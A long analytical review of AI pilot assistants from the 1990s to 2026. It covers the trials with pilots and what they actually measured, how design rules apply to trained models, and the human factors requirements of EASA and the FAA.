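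A majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements between judges. Suppose five of seven pilots accept a route and two reject it because it crosses a power line that isn't on the map. Somebody should check whether the power line exists, however many pilots accepted the route. If the two instead reject it because they prefer the other side of the ridge, the route should pass, because both tactics are safe. If the judges agree on the facts but not on what the rule requires, the people who wrote the rule need to clarify it before anybody repeats the test.

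## What did trials with pilots find?

Most pilots who tried cockpit assistants in the 1990s liked them. The trials provide much weaker evidence about whether the assistants made crews perform better, and almost none about whether following a particular ergonomic rule helped. Several trials had no comparison flights without the assistant, and the others usually compared flights with a complete assistant to flights with none.

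### CASSY and CAMA

For the June 1994 flights, the Munich team connected CASSY to a research aircraft that had a single-seat experimental cockpit in its cabin. The aircraft flew from Braunschweig's regional airport to Frankfurt, Hamburg or Hannover, broke off the approach there and returned. Two pilots flew with CASSY, and Lufthansa pilots observed or joined as second pilot.

The team wanted to test at busy airports because its simulator could not reproduce their air traffic control. CASSY added every instruction from controllers to its flight plan. When controllers gave the aircraft headings to steer, CASSY updated the route by itself. This was faster than using an ordinary flight management system, and the pilot was not distracted by entering data. The result is relevant to Onken's second requirement, relieving an overburdened crew.

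But the instructions reached CASSY in two ways, through the pilot's spoken acknowledgement and through a simulation of a data link not yet in service. The team gave no separate success rates for the two. Speech recognition worked about as well in flight as in the quiet simulator, because the engine noise hardly changed. Pilots generally chose to speak when an input was complicated, such as a radio frequency. This fits the French preference for speech, at least for pilot input.

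The flights also tested the requirement to guide the crew's attention. Pilots made some errors on purpose and others by accident, and the team reported that CASSY detected them and gave suitable warnings. The pilots considered the warnings justified. False warnings were infrequent and never critical.

"Infrequent" is hard to interpret without a count. At one false warning an hour, the whole campaign would have produced only eleven, but an airline pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get 800. The deliberate errors show that CASSY can detect deviations, but they are weak evidence that its warnings help a crew whose attention is elsewhere, because a pilot who flies through his assigned altitude on purpose is already watching the altimeter.

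CAMA had a larger trial in November 1997 and May 1998. Ten German Air Force transport pilots, with little training on the system, each flew a full mission three times in the Munich simulator. They took off in bad weather and crowded airspace, flew low past missile sites to a drop zone, and went home. During the flight, the researchers changed the exit corridor or redirected the pilots to another airport.

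The pilots rated CAMA from 1 (best) to 7 on statements such as "I always understood CAMA's actions". Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought CAMA increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the probability of survival. They describe no missions flown without it, so the pilots had to compare CAMA with their memory of other aircraft.

The rating for understanding is relevant to the French rule about the pilot's logic, but pilots can think they understand a machine and be wrong. A stricter test would be to stop the simulator and ask the pilot what CAMA was about to do. Pilots were also asked whether CAMA had made them aware of their own faults. The faults that matter most, those that neither the pilot nor CAMA noticed, couldn't lower the score for that item.

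Onken wrote in 1999 that this design approach even made it possible to quantify how far a cockpit met the requirements of human-centred automation. But ratings on a seven-point scale quantify what pilots think. The simulator could have supplied a more direct measure of survival, such as how many seconds each aircraft spent within range of a missile site. The team did record flight data and eye movements for a separate analysis.

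In March 2000, experienced air force transport pilots flew with CAMA in the same research aircraft that had carried CASSY, on routes that included low-level sections. Lenz and Onken call these flights successful. The team recorded the sensor inputs and CAMA's internal states to replay the flights in the simulator. Replays help establish why the software gave a certain warning, but they don't show what the crew would have done without it.

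### What nine aircrew would let a machine do

Nine British aircrew, who had flown a wide range of aircraft, assessed the Mission Management Aid just before the project closed. They watched it carry out a scripted attack on a power station in the Harz mountains, without flying it themselves, then filled in questionnaires and discussed what they had seen.

In the script, a fuel transfer failed and the terrain navigation system degraded, so the software suggested climbing to 1,000 feet. When an order came to reach the target three minutes later than planned, the software proposed flying an orbit to use up the extra time. It switched the aircraft's identification equipment to standby at the border, armed the weapons near the target and released decoys when a missile site detected the aircraft.

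The aircrew judged how much authority the machine should have for each task:

| Authority | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Do it and don't tell the pilot | Basic monitoring |
| Do it and tell the pilot | Most other tasks |
| Wait for the pilot's instruction | Changing the route, according to eight of the nine |

Most of the aircrew thought the tasks were suitable for a machine, but three had doubts about letting it choose defensive measures and two about letting it arm the weapons. They readily gave it responsibility for fuel and time but resisted giving it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position and its defence against threats. One likely reason is that fuel and time calculations are mostly arithmetic, which a pilot can check. The defensive decisions depended on sensor data, and many doubted the sensors would be reliable enough, partly because of their experience with radar warning receivers.

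Two of them pointed out that the software chose new routes without considering factors they would normally use, such as weather. The French rule about limits addresses this problem. A script in which the weather never mattered would not have revealed it, even if the demonstration had succeeded.

The aircrew's opinions of the displays also fit the French rules quite well. They found it very useful to see the stretches of the route where a missile could reach them drawn in red on the map, which showed the threat in a spatial form they could use directly. They thought little of a separate display because it was ambiguous. It gave the machine's own interpretation of the risk, which they couldn't check.

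They also agreed they would prefer to change the route themselves while the software kept assessing it for time, fuel and threats. This is closer to the "what if" reasoning in the French rules than to an assistant that proposes a finished plan.

The demonstration showed messages from the software on a separate display, and it was obvious that interruptions could overload the pilot. The project's report concluded that the software needed to prioritise the interruptions, especially at crucial moments. But the aircrew had no aircraft to fly while the messages arrived, so nobody could measure how much the interruptions harmed their flying. The report described the session as more of a demonstration than an assessment, and said that the scripted scenario made it impossible to measure performance under realistic uncertainty.

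### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army put its assistant into a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter. The programme cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 with a year of flights in a modified Apache. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, count more than 90 flight tests. The assistant flew far more than CASSY did, and its flights are good evidence that such software can run in a real aircraft.

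Before those flights, four crews tried the assistant in a full-mission simulator in February and March 1998. Miller (1999) reports in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that the crews trained and flew together, as they would in service, and made their own tactical decisions. The software identified the crew's current tasks and rearranged the displays to suit them. When an unexpected enemy appeared, for example, it replaced navigation symbols with threat symbols and zoomed the map in on the area around the threat. The French rule about fitting the dialogue to the situation requires similar behaviour.

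*Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) reports ratings from what appears to be the same simulation. The crews flew four scenarios with baseline equipment and with an advanced package. After each run, the pilots filled in a standard workload questionnaire and rated their situation awareness. They reported lower workload and higher situation awareness with the advanced package.

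Unlike the CASSY, CAMA and Mission Management Aid trials, this one had a proper comparison. But the advanced package also included extra equipment and longer-range sensors, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the software. If a crew can detect a missile site at 12 kilometres instead of 8, it has 50% more distance in which to react, whether or not an assistant rearranges the display.

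The workload and situation awareness ratings are also not fully independent. Heers and Casper found that situation awareness was related to three of the workload questionnaire's component scales. A pilot who has had an easy run may feel both less busy and better informed, so the second rating adds only a little information to the first.

### The missing French results

No results from pilots using the Copilote Electronique's ground simulation seem to be public. The programme's 1999 retrospective drew lessons for civil aviation, but it is a review, not a trial with pilots. The French procurement agency or the companies may hold an internal evaluation, which would be normal for a combat aircraft project.

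The nine rules came from unusually careful observation of pilots, and the project had a team responsible for checking that the software followed them. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the five companies' software did follow the rules, or whether pilots flew better when it did. Evidence for the rules has to come from other assistants, whose designers mostly weren't trying to follow them.

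### AIR-DA and other recent trials

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran a much better controlled study in the autumn of 2025. It tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in JARVIS, a European research project. According to DLR (2025), 21 commercial pilots took part in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October. Each pilot faced three flight situations, once with AIR-DA and once without:

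| Phase | What AIR-DA did | French rule it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi and take-off | Followed the radio conversation with controllers and helped with their instructions and clearances | Fit the dialogue to the situation |
| Cruise | Supported situation awareness and decisions | Help the pilot anticipate |
| Arrival | Helped prepare the approach and landing | Help the pilot anticipate |

The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and measured workload and situation awareness. The pilots then gave their opinions of AIR-DA and said how far they trusted it. The trial measured far more than the CASSY flights did, and it compared the same pilots with and without help.

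Pilots fly each situation twice, once with the assistant and once without. If the second flight repeats the event from the first, the pilot knows what is coming and needs less help to anticipate it. This makes early warnings look less useful than they would be to a surprised pilot, even if half the pilots fly with the assistant first.

DLR was still evaluating the data in November 2025. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, confirms the design but gives no results. CORDIS's list of the project's output, *Wyniki projektu* (Polish for "project results"), includes validation reports for three "solutions", and those reports may contain the results. No paper giving the AIR-DA results seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

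One of DLR's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. Flights with and without AIR-DA can show whether pilots trust the version they used, and pilots can say whether they wanted more explanation, but a direct answer requires comparing at least two versions that explain different amounts.

In May 2025, four test pilots in the DARWIN project each made one flight in a light aircraft near Gorizia, flying standard patterns and simulated emergencies. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* says the aim was to test the system under realistic conditions. Four flights can reveal practical faults but are far too few to measure a benefit.

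In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz had 14 pilots with Airbus A320 experience try a diversion aid online. The pilots dealt with malfunctions that left plenty of time, and rated the aid favourably overall, though they liked some functions more than others. They used different parts of the interface to consider their options, which slightly supports the French rule about adapting to individual pilots. Since nobody was flying, the trial doesn't show whether they could use the aid under pressure.

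A trial in the United States put 24 student test pilots in a Learjet with and without an AI assistant, according to FlightGlobal. Stanford University (2026) wrote in January that researchers were still analysing the results.

### Acceptance is easier to measure than performance

The main trials measured quite different things, so a success in one doesn't mean the same as a success in another:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main measures |
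|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Management Aid, about 1993 | 9 aircrew | None | Acceptance of each task, usefulness of the displays |
| CASSY, 1994 | 2 pilots, plus Lufthansa pilots | None with the same flights | Acceptance, whether warnings were correct |
| CAMA simulator, 1997 and 1998 | 10 pilots | None described | Acceptance, understanding, perceived safety |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate simulator, 1998 | 8 pilots in 4 crews | Baseline equipment | Ratings of workload and situation awareness |
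| AIR-DA simulator, 2025 | 21 pilots | No assistant | Workload, situation awareness, eye movements, decisions, trust |

Developers had good reason to care about pilot acceptance, because even an assistant that plans well can't help pilots who switch it off. Miller and Dorneich recall that most such programmes struggled with "conservative, mistrusting" pilots and changed their designs to suit them. Miller writes that the helicopter team put pilot acceptance above everything else.

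Pilots may like an assistant that makes their decisions worse. If Zhang and colleagues had asked pilots only whether the aid's advice to divert to Hanover was clear and easy to use, the pilots could have rated the aid well, even though the advice didn't take other traffic into account.

The number of correct warnings is a better measure of an assistant's usefulness, but a correct warning helps little if the crew already knows about the problem. If an assistant detects 50 altitude errors and the crew would have corrected 48 of them within a few seconds anyway, only two of its warnings helped, and the rest just interrupted the crew. A trial can measure this only by recording what similar crews do without the warnings.

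Workload ratings also need to be read alongside a second measure. A pilot who stops checking the route because the assistant does it will report a lower workload. That is good if the assistant is right and the pilot can still take over, but it could also be an early sign of overreliance.

SafeTeam's researchers had several airline pilots use its assistant for unstable approaches in a simulator in Munich. They found a safety benefit, especially in whether pilots broke off a landing when required. Airlines already set limits for a stable approach, so the researchers could judge the pilots' actions against them.

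Even this measure is incomplete without a count of the good landings that pilots abandoned because of a false prediction, since an assistant that told pilots to break off every approach would achieve perfect compliance.

### Why a successful trial says little about a rule

A trial with and without an assistant tests everything in the assistant at once. Suppose researchers measure how long crews take to choose a diversion airport, and add a third version that most trials leave out. The figures are invented:

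| Version | Average time to choose |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 seconds |
| Assistant that advises only after the emergency begins | 125 seconds |
| Same assistant, but it also prepares the crew beforehand | 120 seconds |

A trial that compared only the first and last rows would show that the assistant saved 60 seconds. Having the airports, weather and fuel in one list accounts for 55 of those seconds, and the rule about anticipation accounts for the other 5. Because the trial wouldn't separate the two effects, the assistant's designers might credit the saving to the rule, since they had followed it.

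With other numbers, the rule could account for nearly all of the benefit, or it could do harm that the list's benefit outweighs. The usual trial would have the same result in all of these cases, so it can justify buying the assistant but can't show whether the rule helps.

Testing all nine French rules this way would be expensive. If an assistant can either follow or break each rule, there are 512 possible versions. Breaking one rule at a time reduces this to nine comparisons, but the AIR-DA study needed about a month of simulator time for just one. Developers also have little reason to spend money on a version they expect to be worse, particularly near the end of a project.

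The rules are also hard to test separately. If engineers switch off early forecasts to test the rule about anticipation, the pilot also gets fewer messages, which reduces saturation. The benefit of less saturation might then hide any harm from losing the forecasts. A fair test would give both groups the same messages in the same words and change only when they arrive.

Some rules would be fairly easy to test, such as the principle that the crew and the assistant should each have information about the other's intentions. The helicopter assistant had four small buttons on each pilot's panel that showed its estimate of what the crew was doing, and the pilot could press one to correct it. Researchers could switch these buttons off for half of the runs and count how often the assistant kept helping with the wrong task.

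Researchers could test the rule about workload in a similar way. Brand and Schulte built a helicopter assistant that estimates the crew's current and future workload and adjusts how strongly it intervenes, then tried it with pilots in a simulator. To isolate the effect of this adjustment, researchers could give one group that assistant and another group an otherwise identical one that always intervenes in the same way.

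### Studies that compare two versions

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the rule about anticipation. They compared pilots who had hints before the emergency with pilots who had only recommendations once it began. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the hints also marked possible problems in colour, which might have helped pilots even if the colours had appeared only during the emergency. Another group that received the hints only once the emergency began would separate the effect of timing from that of the added information.

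The most direct evidence for the rule about the pilot's logic comes from a master's thesis at DLR, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024). Ternus tested an assistant that monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, gives recommendations and looks for alternate airports. Eighteen pilots used it in an A320 simulator, and one group got more details explaining its output than the other.

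The pilots were willing to use the assistant and gave it a usability score of about 75 out of 100. More explanation did not significantly change how trustworthy they found it. In the second session only, however, pilots given more detail were more likely to feel they had enough information to trust the assistant to the right degree.

The lack of a difference in trust is weak evidence against explanations. If the groups had nine pilots each, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large, about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The exception could be due to chance, because comparing answers to many questions occasionally produces a difference even when there is no real effect.

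Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, reaches a similar conclusion after comparing two versions of the same assistant. More transparency did not necessarily raise trust, but it helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate. That would be a better result than higher trust, since explanations should make pilots more doubtful when the advice is poor. To confirm it, researchers would have to include some bad recommendations and count how many each group accepted.

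Researchers have also tested three navigation displays with eight helicopter pilots: a basic display, one that suggested a single route, and one that showed the range of routes that would work. The pilots made significantly worse decisions about where to fly when the display suggested a single route. Eight pilots is a small sample, but the result supports the British aircrew, who had asked in questionnaires three decades earlier to choose the route themselves and have the machine check it.

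## Do the rules still hold for assistants that learn from data, and what do authorities require?

Most of the French rules describe what a pilot needs, which doesn't depend on how engineers build the software. A fuel warning that arrives too late is useless whether it comes from a written rule or a trained model. But three of the nine rules, which require the assistant to know its limits, behave consistently and respect the pilot's logic, were easier to follow because people had written down the assistant's knowledge. Developers of a trained model have to achieve these properties another way.

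In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that engineers normally break a requirement for the whole system into smaller ones until each part of the software has its own. Learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully this way because it depends on the training data as well as the program.

| Rule | With written knowledge | With a trained model | What developers can offer instead |
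|---|---|---|---|
| Know and respect its own limits | A situation that matches no rule is easy to detect | The model produces an answer for any input | Limits on the operating domain, confidence estimates |
| Be consistent | The same facts trigger the same rules, taken from one expert | The data mix many pilots' styles, and some models vary their answers at random | Frozen models, tests with slightly changed inputs |
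| Respect the pilot's logic | The software can display the rules it used | Its calculations don't correspond to steps a pilot would recognise | Explanations that come with the advice |

### Knowing its own limits

Developers can program a rule-based assistant to mark a new missile as unknown when it has no entry for it. A trained model has no entries to check, so it produces an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data.

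One remedy is to specify the conditions in which the model works, called its operational domain, and have separate software check that the flight stays within them. In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance for developers of machine-learning systems, EASA asks for this monitoring and for users to be told when the system leaves the domain.

Engineers need to check that the training data cover combinations of quantities as well as each quantity separately, because an aircraft could be within the limits for every quantity and still be in a combination that the data don't include. Suppose ten quantities, such as temperature, weight and runway length, describe a take-off, and engineers divide each into five bands. That gives 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. A million recorded take-offs can cover at most about a tenth of them, and would cover far fewer because most take-offs are alike.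 An EASA research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, has worked on methods for judging whether data are complete and representative enough.

A domain check also can't catch errors inside the domain. In the Telluride experiment, the language model was there to help with take-offs, yet it recommended the wrong flap setting for one.

The other remedy is a confidence estimate. An assistant is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. That can be true on average and still mislead the pilot, as in this invented example:

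| Situations | Number | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 90% | 855 (95%) |
| Unusual | 100 | 90% | 45 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 (90%) |

The overall figure is exactly right, but in unusual situations, when the pilot most needs to know, the assistant is wrong more than half the time. Testers would have to check calibration separately for these situations, which have the least data.

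Pilots also need time to interpret a percentage, and showing a bare score in the cockpit would conflict with the French rule about the pilot's logic. It would be better to use the score inside the software, so that when it falls below some threshold the assistant shows only the data, without a recommendation.

### Behaving consistently

IMASSA wanted the Copilote Electronique to use one expert's style in each domain. But training data usually come from many pilots, and mixing their styles can produce actions that none of them would take.

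Suppose half the pilots in the data pass a radar site by turning 30 degrees left and half by turning 30 degrees right. Engineers often train a model to minimise the average squared error. A model that always turns left is right half the time and 60 degrees off the other half, for an average squared error of 1,800. A model that flies straight at the radar is always 30 degrees off, for an average of 900, so training favours it. Developers can avoid this by making the model choose between left and right, but then a slight change in the input may reverse its choice.

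Language models add another kind of inconsistency, because they may complete a task in one run and fail it in another. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, the best model's overall success rate was 19.2 percentage points higher than the share of tasks it completed in all three runs. The difference comes from tasks it completed in only one or two runs. Since it completed each of these at most two-thirds of the time, they must make up at least 28.8% of all tasks (19.2 ÷ ⅔). A conventional rule-based program would normally do the same thing all three times.

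Engineers can switch off the random element so that the same input always produces the same output. But no two flights supply exactly the same input, so testers should also change the wind by a knot, or reword the pilot's question, and check whether the advice stays the same.

Freezing the model before certification stops it from changing in service, but developers will still need to correct it. In a rule-based assistant, an engineer can change the rule for fuel reminders without changing the others. Retraining a model to fix its fuel reminders could also alter its advice about weather, so the team has to repeat all the tests.

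### Respecting the pilot's logic

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a preprint about AI partners for pilots and air traffic controllers, states that no amount of theoretical training will enable pilots to follow a trained model unless designers add a layer that explains its output. Pilots who don't come to trust the assistant will reject its advice.

But an added explanation may not be the real reason. A rule-based assistant can show the rule it applied, whereas a language model can write a sensible reason that had little to do with its choice. Suppose the assistant recommends Bordeaux "because of the long runway". A tester can shorten the runway in the data and run the case again. If the assistant still recommends Bordeaux but now cites the weather, a pilot who checked the runway may have checked the wrong thing. Sometimes both reasons are valid, so the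 tester needs many such cases.

A test like this would suit FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from the company Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. It shares its name with the airline decision method. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. Kairós says that the crew can trace the software's reasoning and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Being a finalist doesn't establish that the crew can trace that reasoning in the time available.

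Accurate explanations can still be useful. In Ternus's study, more detailed explanations helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate.

### AdaptiveCoPilot: fitting the message to the brain

To fit the dialogue to the pilot's workload, as the French rule requires, designers need some measure of that workload. Earlier designers mostly estimated it from what the pilot was doing. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried measuring it from brain activity in *AdaptiveCoPilot*.

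Their system shines near-infrared light into the front of the pilot's head and records how much the tissue absorbs, which shows changes in blood oxygen. A classifier uses these measurements to label the pilot's working memory, perception and attention as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, uses the labels from the last ten seconds, the current task and the pilot's gaze direction to select how to present the next step and in how much detail. The system can show text, speak, or display a ghostly hand pointing at the right control.

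Before building their system, Wen and colleagues showed draft rules to three experts: a retired fighter pilot, a flight instructor and a researcher in airline training. The experts thought experienced pilots would find repeated visual cues distracting during take-off, when a spoken prompt is often sufficient. If the pilot misses something critical, such as raising the landing gear, the system should add a visual cue to the spoken one. All three wanted the system to be a flexible assistant and not give rigid commands.

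The team combined such advice with theories of workload to write 28 strategies. An overloaded pilot gets mainly visual cues, limited to the essentials, while an underloaded pilot gets more detail through more channels to hold their attention. The French rules include a warning against saturation, but their published summary contains nothing about boredom, so the advice for underloaded pilots is an addition. The advice for overloaded pilots is harder to reconcile with the interviews, because the experts preferred speech during take-off, when a pilot may well be overloaded.

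Eight licensed pilots then tried the system in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. Each worked through nine procedures from the preflight checklist three times: with only the checklist and error alerts, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with adaptive guidance. The odds in this table come from converting the study's statistical coefficients:

| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with checklist only | Adaptive guidance compared with random form |
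|---|---|---|
| Odds of optimal working-memory load | About 2 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Odds of optimal perception load | About 4 times as high | About a third lower |
| Odds of optimal attention load | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

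The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 against the checklist alone). More importantly, pilots with adaptive guidance made more errors than pilots who had only the checklist (p = 0.02), even though they spent more time in a state the classifier labelled optimal. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tips may have made pilots complacent, while working from the checklist kept the others concentrating. If so, a designer who adjusts an assistant until the brain signal looks optimal may make the crew less careful.

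The workload results are also less certain than their p-values (below 0.001) suggest. The classifier produced ten labels a second, each from a sliding ten-second window, so neighbouring labels shared nearly all their data. The thousands of labels from eight people are therefore not independent observations. Technical problems also made some of the brain data from two of the eight unusable.

The experiment also tested only part of the French rule. Guidance always appeared if the pilot hadn't started the next action within ten seconds of the last correct one. The system adapted the form and length of a message but never delayed it until the pilot was less busy. And since nobody was flying, the pilots had no missile to evade or altitude to hold when a message arrived.

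The language model may not have been necessary either. Three labels with three possible values each give 27 combinations, and the strategies were already written down, so an engineer could put a fixed choice for each combination into a table. The table would be easier to inspect and would always behave the same way. A fourth condition using such a table would have shown whether the model's use of the task and gaze data added anything.

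Even with a table, a pilot could get a voice for a step one time and a pointing hand for the same step the next, depending on a brain state the pilot can't observe. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected changes may confuse users. The pilots interviewed for the Pilot's Associate had preferred help that depended on things they could see for themselves.

AdaptiveCoPilot tested the use of a language model to choose the form of a message, the Telluride experiment to answer questions, and Yuan and colleagues' benchmark to carry out emergency procedures. None tested whether a model can decide when to speak to a pilot who is busy flying.

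### The cockpit rule already in force

Nothing about AI appears in the main human factors rule for the cockpits of large aircraft, but it would apply to an assistant that a manufacturer installs in one. It has the same number on both sides of the Atlantic, 25.1302. EASA added it to its certification specifications in 2007, and the FAA added it to US regulations in 2013. In summary, it requires that:

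- Controls and information are clear, and the crew can reach and use them in a way that suits the urgency and frequency of the task.
- The crew can tell what effect their actions have had, if safety depends on it.
- Equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously wherever its behaviour matters to the operation, and the crew can intervene.
- As far as practicable, the crew can manage the errors that people will foreseeably make with the equipment.

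The third requirement is much like the French rule about consistency, and it would be the hardest for a language model to meet. The rule sets no numerical limit, so a manufacturer and an inspector would have to agree on what counts as predictable. They would probably not accept a model that sometimes leaves out a step in an emergency procedure.

The rule applies only to installed equipment. An assistant on a pilot's tablet would come under separate operating rules, although the pilot could rely on it just as heavily.

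### EASA's levels and human factors objectives

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA describes four broad levels, from 0 to 3, and its guidance subdivides the upper three. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct contact with the user and without a link to decisions | Sorts recorded flight data after landing |
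| 1A | Supports the user with information | Highlights a notice that a runway has closed |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of labour | Enters the new route once the crew has chosen an airport |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares a goal, takes initiative and negotiates who does what | Offers to handle the radio while the crew deals with smoke |
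| 3A | Runs the operation while a person can intervene | Flies the aircraft under supervision from the ground |
| 3B | Runs the operation and nobody can intervene | Flies the aircraft alone |

Most of the assistants in the trials would be at level 1B or 2A. CAMA changed its own plan when it recognised the pilot's intent, which took it some way towards 2B.

The concept paper's human factors objectives for collaboration go further than the French rules. EASA wants such a system to build its own picture of the situation and help maintain a shared one with the user. It should ask for a cross-check when procedures require one. If the crew's strategy is poor, it should suggest a better one and argue for it, and if the crew makes a bad decision under time pressure, it should alert them. These last objectives are closer to Onken's requirement to guide the crew's attention than to what the Pilot's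 Associate pilots wanted, which was a system that follows the human's lead.

EASA also wants evidence that people can do what the design requires of them. In its 2026 conference paper, the agency points out that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations, and what the system should *not* be used for. An applicant could answer the second question for a diversion aid by stating that it takes no account of other traffic. But a similar briefing did not prevent the Hanover mistake in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the applicant would also need to show that crews act on that limitation.

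### What the 2025 teaming requirements add

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* organises its requirements into eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Designers can scale them to the maturity of the design and the autonomy of the AI. The preprint uses a cockpit assistant to show how they apply, and it treats the step from 2A to 2B as the point where an assistant may stop being "just more automation".

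During a diversion, for example, cooperation means that the captain chooses Bordeaux, and the assistant enters the route and reports that it has done so. Under collaboration, the assistant might object that Bordeaux will be full, propose Toulouse and offer to call the airline while the captain reviews the approach. The two then have to share the assistant's assessment of Bordeaux and the captain's reasons for preferring it. It must also be clear to both which of them is calling the airline, or each may leave the call to the other.

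Several of the preprint's concerns have a close relative among the older rules:

| Concern in the preprint | Closest older rule | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't follow the model's calculations | Respect the pilot's logic | Designers have to build the explanation separately |
| The crew and the AI need shared situation awareness | Billings's principle that each must know the other's intent | They have to keep sharing it as the situation changes |
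| The division of tasks can change in real time | Fit the dialogue to the situation and workload | The AI may propose the change |
| A language model can seem like a person | Prefer speech to text | Natural speech may itself encourage too much trust |
| Reporting systems need categories for human-AI errors | None of the nine | The requirement applies to organisations after delivery |

The last row matters because the French rules were for the companies designing the system, while the preprint also considers what happens once it is in service. In the United States, pilots who report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System have immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions, and safety researchers have used those reports for decades. The preprint suggests that this immunity may need to be reconsidered if assistants report deviations automatically, since a pilot who expects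 the assistant to report every error may have reason to switch it off.

In January 2025, according to the preprint, no AI system in civil aviation could negotiate with people and start tasks on its own initiative. The requirements for collaboration are therefore mostly predictions about how crews will work with such a system, as in any work analysis done before the new tool exists.

### Which texts are binding in late 2026?

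European rules specific to AI in the cockpit are still proposals or guidance:

| Text | Position | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule 25.1302 | In force | Yes, for large aircraft |
| European specification 25.1302 | In force | In itself a standard, but binding once it is part of the basis for certifying an aircraft |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in phases | Yes, but it reaches aircraft mainly through aviation rules |
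| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | No |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | No |
| EASA's first proposal on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Published in November 2025, with comments closed in March 2026 | No |
| EASA's second proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 | No |

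The AI Act does not directly impose its full requirements for high-risk systems on certified aircraft equipment. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's two proposals are meant to supply the details.

The first proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". By 10 September 2026, the comment period had ended but EASA had not yet responded, according to AVweb.

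EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on these general specifications for 2027. EASA can adopt them itself, as it does its other technical standards. Changes to the regulations for areas such as aircraft certification and pilot licensing have to go through the Commission. EASA planned to consult on those changes in 2026 and send the Commission an opinion, its formal recommendation for a new law, in 2027. Aerodromes and other remaining areas would follow in 2028. A manufacturer that wants to certify a trained assistant before then has to agree on much of the evidence with EASA case by case, using the concept papers as a guide.

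Issue 02 of the concept paper dealt only with machine learning, so it would not have suited the Copilote Electronique. Proposed Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which includes software that reasons from written knowledge. EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. If EASA keeps the wider scope, an assistant with hand-written rules will also need to meet expectations for AI.

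### The FAA's position

The FAA has no equivalent set of human factors rules for AI. In its non-binding 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it favours working within the existing safety system, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards.

The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Inspectors can test a frozen model and know that the same one will fly, but a model that adapts to each pilot may soon differ from the version they tested. CASSY's adjustment to individual pilots raised a small version of this problem in the 1990s.

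The FAA also wants developers to avoid personifying AI. It treats AI as a tool and holds the people who design and use it responsible. EASA also keeps responsibility with people, but its collaboration category allows for a system that argues, negotiates and shares goals. This difference could affect the interface. Under the FAA's approach, a designer might have the assistant display "Bordeaux: parking full", whereas a designer working towards EASA's level 2B might have it say, "I'd rather go to Toulouse." The second wording is more natural in conversation, but a tired pilot may defer to it more easily.

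The FAA and EASA agreed in 2026 to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies and to integrate automated flight-deck technologies faster, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). They also want to expand the use of portable electronic devices in the cockpit. That could make AI assistants easier to introduce on tablets than as installed equipment, which has to satisfy 25.1302.
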